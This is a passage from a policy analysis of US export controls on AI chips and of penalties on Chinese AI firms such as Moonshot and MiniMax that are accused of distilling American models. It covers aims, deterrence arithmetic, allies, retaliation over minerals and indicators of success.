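The case for tightening export controls rests on how few chips China can make. Feith's testimony, published by the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The same forecasters, at the Institute for Progress in Washington, had expected rented foreign data centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Strict enforcement could therefore remove a large part of the compute Chinese firms were counting on. Anthropic also argues that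 tighter controls could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028, though it competes with the firms it wants to restrict.

Critics reply that years of tightening controls didn't stop China from catching up. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap between U.S. and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three as the controls expanded. But those controls were leaky, so evidence from 2027 will be a much fairer test of tight controls.

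Those who want to sell older chips would raise the export limit as technology improves. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, the consultant Paul Triolo says this sliding scale would protect the most advanced technology while keeping American companies in the Chinese market, where they can see what their competitors are doing. A second Brookings article adds that high-end chip controls make less sense if superintelligence isn't imminent and firms compete mostly on price and ease of use. Beijing has come close to defeating this strategy by refusing most H200s. The strategy would look more promising if Beijing let in the chips waiting in Hong Kong.

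Lennart Heim sets out his strategy in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), which predicted that China would probably match American models that year. That was too early, but China lags by only a few months, so his advice remains relevant. He wants Washington to worry less about parity and use America's much larger stock of chips to transform the economy. CEPA, another Washington think tank, also expects China to reach advanced AI within a few years whatever the United States does. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects Beijing to pool its chips so that at least one laboratory can nearly match its American competitors. That wouldn't worry Heim much, because chips used by one laboratory aren't available to the rest of the economy.

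His strategy is weakest against a model that is dangerous even in small numbers, such as one that helps criminals carry out cyberattacks. It also can't fully replace chip controls, because the American advantage in compute would shrink if China could buy chips freely.

Combining supply and demand measures lets each cover gaps left by the other. When OpenAI and Anthropic blocked Moonshot, it reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models. A firm that risked losing valuable foreign business would have a reason not to look for another American model to copy. That reason weakens as firms earn more of their money in China, which MiniMax already does.

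### Choosing an aim

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the November rule is meant to stop firms from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. That explains how the rule supports those restrictions, but not what Washington wants any of them to achieve. Kilcrease recommends that officials decide in advance what would count as success or failure, and what they will not do.

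Washington could reasonably aim for delay, changed conduct or mutual restraint, and each needs different tools:

- Delay needs restrictions that stay in place however well Chinese firms behave, such as those on chipmaking machines.
- Changed conduct, such as an end to covert distillation, needs penalties that stop when the conduct does.
- Mutual restraint needs limits on American developers too, and a way for each side to check the other.

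One chip control can't serve all three aims. If Washington would lift the control in return for an end to distillation, it can't rely on that control for a lasting delay. But a control that Washington would never lift gives Moonshot no reason to behave differently. The simplest solution is to use each instrument for one aim. Washington could keep equipment controls out of negotiations and make penalties on named firms depend on what those firms do.

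### Penalties that lift

Like Khawam, IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues for larger or more likely penalties. An article on the national security site War on the Rocks complains that Anthropic paid a record copyright settlement in an American court, while no court or other forum could make Moonshot pay anything.

But a penalty changes a firm's conduct only if the firm is less likely to suffer it after stopping. A firm should stop copying if

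(p − q) × F > G

where p is the chance of a penalty if it continues, q is the chance of the same penalty if it stops, F is the size of the penalty and G is the gain from copying. In the earlier example, with a gain of 140 million yuan and a penalty of 2 billion, the two chances must differ by more than 7 percentage points. If the firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Washington will punish it anyway, simply for being a strong Chinese developer, the chance of punishment for copying must exceed 17 percent.

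Chinese firms have had good reason to think p is low. Kharon, a sanctions research company, reported in July that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List for eight months, the longest gap since 2008. Leland Miller, who sits on a commission that advises Congress on China, told Kharon that officials in both countries had orders from the top not to break the trade truce.

q is close to one for Z.ai, which is already on the Entity List with no promised way off. Offering to take the company off the list in exchange for verified good conduct would lower q.

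Relief has to depend on a condition both sides can observe. Requiring a firm to "stop distilling" is too vague when firms work through false accounts and resellers. A better condition would be that several American companies pool their records and trace no copying to the firm for six months.

The companies can also impose their own penalties. In June, OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation, according to the Atlantic Council. Companies can impose and reverse suspensions quickly, but a suspension mainly cuts off one source of data.

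Closing a market works better as a threat than as a penalty. A ban that covered the United States and its allies could cost MiniMax up to $325 million a year at its claimed August rate of sales. Once the ban took effect, MiniMax would no longer have that income to protect and could only hope to regain it, which would become less likely as its customers moved to other suppliers. Washington could preserve more of its leverage by first banning only new contracts.

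### Rules that firms can plan on

Relief is worth little to a firm if the rules may change before the firm receives it. Firms had particular reason to worry about this in November. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying of the remote access rule, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". If the Treasury and the National Security Council write the rules, firms can't learn much about the next one from BIS.

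President Trump then lobbied Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, who had just left as chief executive and is one of the strongest supporters of selling chips to China. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that Beijing would see Huang's return as a sign that Trump believes in technology exports to China, whatever others in Washington want. A firm that expects the controls to loosen may prefer to wait instead of changing how it works.

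Bargaining over the controls creates the same problem. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises successive administrations for treating chips as a prize to restrict or trade. When Washington agreed to H200 sales in return for a 25 percent cut, it showed Beijing that it would relax at least some of its security restrictions for money. China's Commerce Ministry now says the November rule violates the understanding between the two presidents, which makes the rule a subject of negotiation whether or not BIS wants that.

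The chip bills before Congress would make the controls harder to trade away, but they could also make relief harder to grant, because a president can't lift a ban written into law. Congress could avoid this conflict by setting the chip limits in law and leaving penalties on named firms to the president, with published conditions for ending them.

### Allies

A combined strategy needs more help from other governments than chip controls do. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan can block many of the important chips and machines, but MiniMax can sell its models almost anywhere. Singapore, one of its largest foreign markets, is among the five countries that need licences under the November rule. It would probably want something in return before turning away a Chinese customer.

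Washington has offered such rewards before. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes exemptions in the December 2024 rules for countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, that adopted similar controls. Washington could likewise exempt countries from the new chip licences if they applied the same security test to Chinese models.

Chatham House proposes a layered system in which allies would limit the compute available for training, control who can send queries to advanced models and at what scale, and verify who uses those models through the cloud. A firm would find it harder to get around all three layers than one. But if each country ran its own system, firms would look for gaps between them. Chatham House also warns that inconsistent American policy makes it hard for allies to plan.

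Fear of China may matter as much as confusion about Washington. Sam Goodman of the China Strategic Risks Institute in London told Kharon that European efforts to reduce dependence on Chinese minerals slow whenever tensions ease. European governments have also reacted cautiously to China's recent pressure on Japan.

### Enforcement and costs at home

The November rule gives BIS, which Kharon calls understaffed, a lot to check, including what Chinese customers do with the chips they rent. Selling some chips while banning others makes this harder, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the H200 policy has created ambiguity and enforcement problems. A combined strategy would also require BIS to track how each laboratory behaves. If BIS couldn't do that, Washington would punish firms that had stopped and miss firms that hadn't, which would raise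 q and lower p.

Controls also need political support at home, where the companies that lose sales have strong reasons to fight them. Bloomfield and Gordon explain that this support was easier to win during the Cold War because technology companies didn't want to anger the federal government, which paid for 65 percent of American research and development in 1960. By 2024 its share was 19 percent, and businesses paid 75 percent. Chinese orders made up more than a fifth of sales at companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. Federal Reserve researchers found that chip controls had reduced the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion.

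Bloomfield and Gordon propose tax credits for the industries that controls affect. The credits would offset some of the lost sales, which should weaken opposition to the controls and keep companies investing in research.

One objection is that chipmakers are already selling everything they can make, so losing the Chinese market doesn't reduce their output. Bloomfield and Gordon answer that companies base long-term research on the size of the market they expect. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that Nvidia would do less research in 2027 without a credit.

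They give more weight to the complaint that the government would be giving money to some of the world's richest companies, and suggest limiting the credits to additional research spending. Even then, Nvidia could take the credit and keep lobbying to sell in China. The credits would do more to keep the controls politically stable if they ended when the controls did, because Nvidia would then lose the credits by getting the controls lifted.

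### Preparing for retaliation

Tighter controls can make Beijing less willing to help change what Chinese firms do. Beijing can also hurt American industry directly by restricting mineral exports. China produces about 80 percent of the world's natural graphite and 99 percent of its primary low-purity gallium, which is used in chips and military equipment. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to new chip controls. During the 2025 trade war, it began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and magnets made with them, then announced much wider controls that October.

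Beijing suspended the gallium ban and the October controls in the truce of November 2025. Its retaliation since then has been narrower. In June 2026, after the Pentagon added 65 Chinese companies to its military list, China barred exports of goods with possible military uses to ten American companies. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) names MP Materials and USA Rare Earth among the ten. Both could help the United States replace Chinese supplies. In August, China tightened controls on drone exports because of other American restrictions and called its response "overall restrained", according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

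On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the remote access rule (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A week later it extended the pause on the gallium ban anyway. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told The Straits Times that China's response would depend on how much American actions hurt Chinese companies. If he is right, Washington should expect more retaliation if the rule works than if Chinese companies can get around it.

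Beijing could retaliate soon without announcing new measures, by letting its suspension of rare earth controls expire. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China has extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027. The American suspension of the rule on subsidiaries of listed companies ends the same day. Five weeks later, foreign data centres face a deadline for licences to keep serving large Chinese customers.

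The United States and its allies need stockpiles to cover the first months of a cutoff, and mines and processing plants outside China to replace the supply after that. New mines also need some protection against a sudden fall in prices like the one that ruined Molycorp. Triolo lists several American efforts on minerals, including Project Vault, Pax Silica and FORGE, but expects that duplicating even part of China's supply chain will take many years and hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks Beijing will probably never license rare earth magnets for American military use, so weapons makers need stocks whether or not the truce lasts.

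Kilcrease recommends that officials allow time to fix economic weaknesses before they apply pressure. Washington tightened its chip rules in November, before most of that work was done.

### One firm, step by step

Moonshot would be a good first case, because American officials have accused it publicly and it wants revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google that Washington can block. Washington could proceed as follows:

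1. It publishes its evidence that Moonshot copied American models through false accounts.
2. It forbids the three clouds to share revenue with Moonshot, and says it will impose blocking sanctions if the copying continues after 90 days.
3. It promises to lift the ban if OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta trace no copying to Moonshot for six months.
4. If Moonshot meets the condition, the cloud deals go ahead. If it copies again, the ban returns and the sanctions follow.

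Suppose the deals would bring Moonshot $150 million a year, copying is worth $100 million a year to it, and it sees an 80 percent chance that Washington will keep its promise. The deals are then worth 0.8 × 150 = $120 million to a firm that stops. But Moonshot could also copy secretly and hope to get the deals as well. If d is the chance of being caught, it does better to stop only if

d × 120 > 100

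The American companies would have to catch it more than five times in six, which is a lot to ask. Now suppose Moonshot also expects sanctions worth $250 million a year if it is caught:

d × (120 + 250) > 100

A 28 percent chance of being caught is then enough to deter Moonshot. This is the best argument for combining a reward with a penalty, but the combination works only if Moonshot finds both credible.

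BIS would have to make clear that running Kimi on American clouds doesn't count as supplying computing power to a Chinese firm.

Moonshot would most likely first cut back on direct copying and buy more data from resellers, so the American companies would have to watch the resellers too. Moonshot would probably need Beijing's permission to cooperate with any American inquiry. Beijing might refuse if it had just lost a dispute over chips, and might agree if the deal brought in foreign revenue without giving up ownership.

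If the plan worked, the cloud deals would make Moonshot's next model more profitable. That would be a mistake if Washington wants to slow Chinese AI development, but acceptable if its goal is honest conduct.

### Indicators

Officials would need to choose the aim before reading the results, because the same figure can indicate success or failure depending on the aim.

| Indicator | Recent figure | Success if the aim is delay | Success if the aim is changed conduct |
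|---|---|---|---|
| Training spending | MiniMax spent $297 million on all research in the first half of 2026 | It falls, or buys less progress | More of it goes to original data |
| Release interval | About six months between major Moonshot models | It grows to a year or more | It may grow at first, then recover |
| Share of domestic chips | 41 percent of Chinese AI chip sales in 2025 | It rises only because fewer foreign chips arrive | Little bearing |
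| Overseas revenue | 60.8 percent of MiniMax's total in the first half of 2026 | It falls as customers choose newer models | It holds up for firms that comply and falls for the rest |

The time between model releases may give the earliest answer. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects this time to double to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but the November rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The possible delay suggests Z.ai still needs foreign data centres, even though it reportedly trained GLM-5 on Huawei's chips.

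The distillation crackdown began only weeks before the rule, so a delay at either company could come from both measures. Meituan would make a useful comparison because it trained its last large model on Chinese chips. If Moonshot slows much more than Meituan, the loss of rented chips is the more likely cause.

The domestic share of chip purchases can rise without any increase in domestic sales, so it is easy to misread. Suppose Chinese firms buy 41 units of domestic computing and 59 of foreign computing, and foreign purchases then fall to 20. The domestic share rises from 41 to 67 percent, although domestic suppliers sell no more than before and Chinese firms get 39 percent less new computing.
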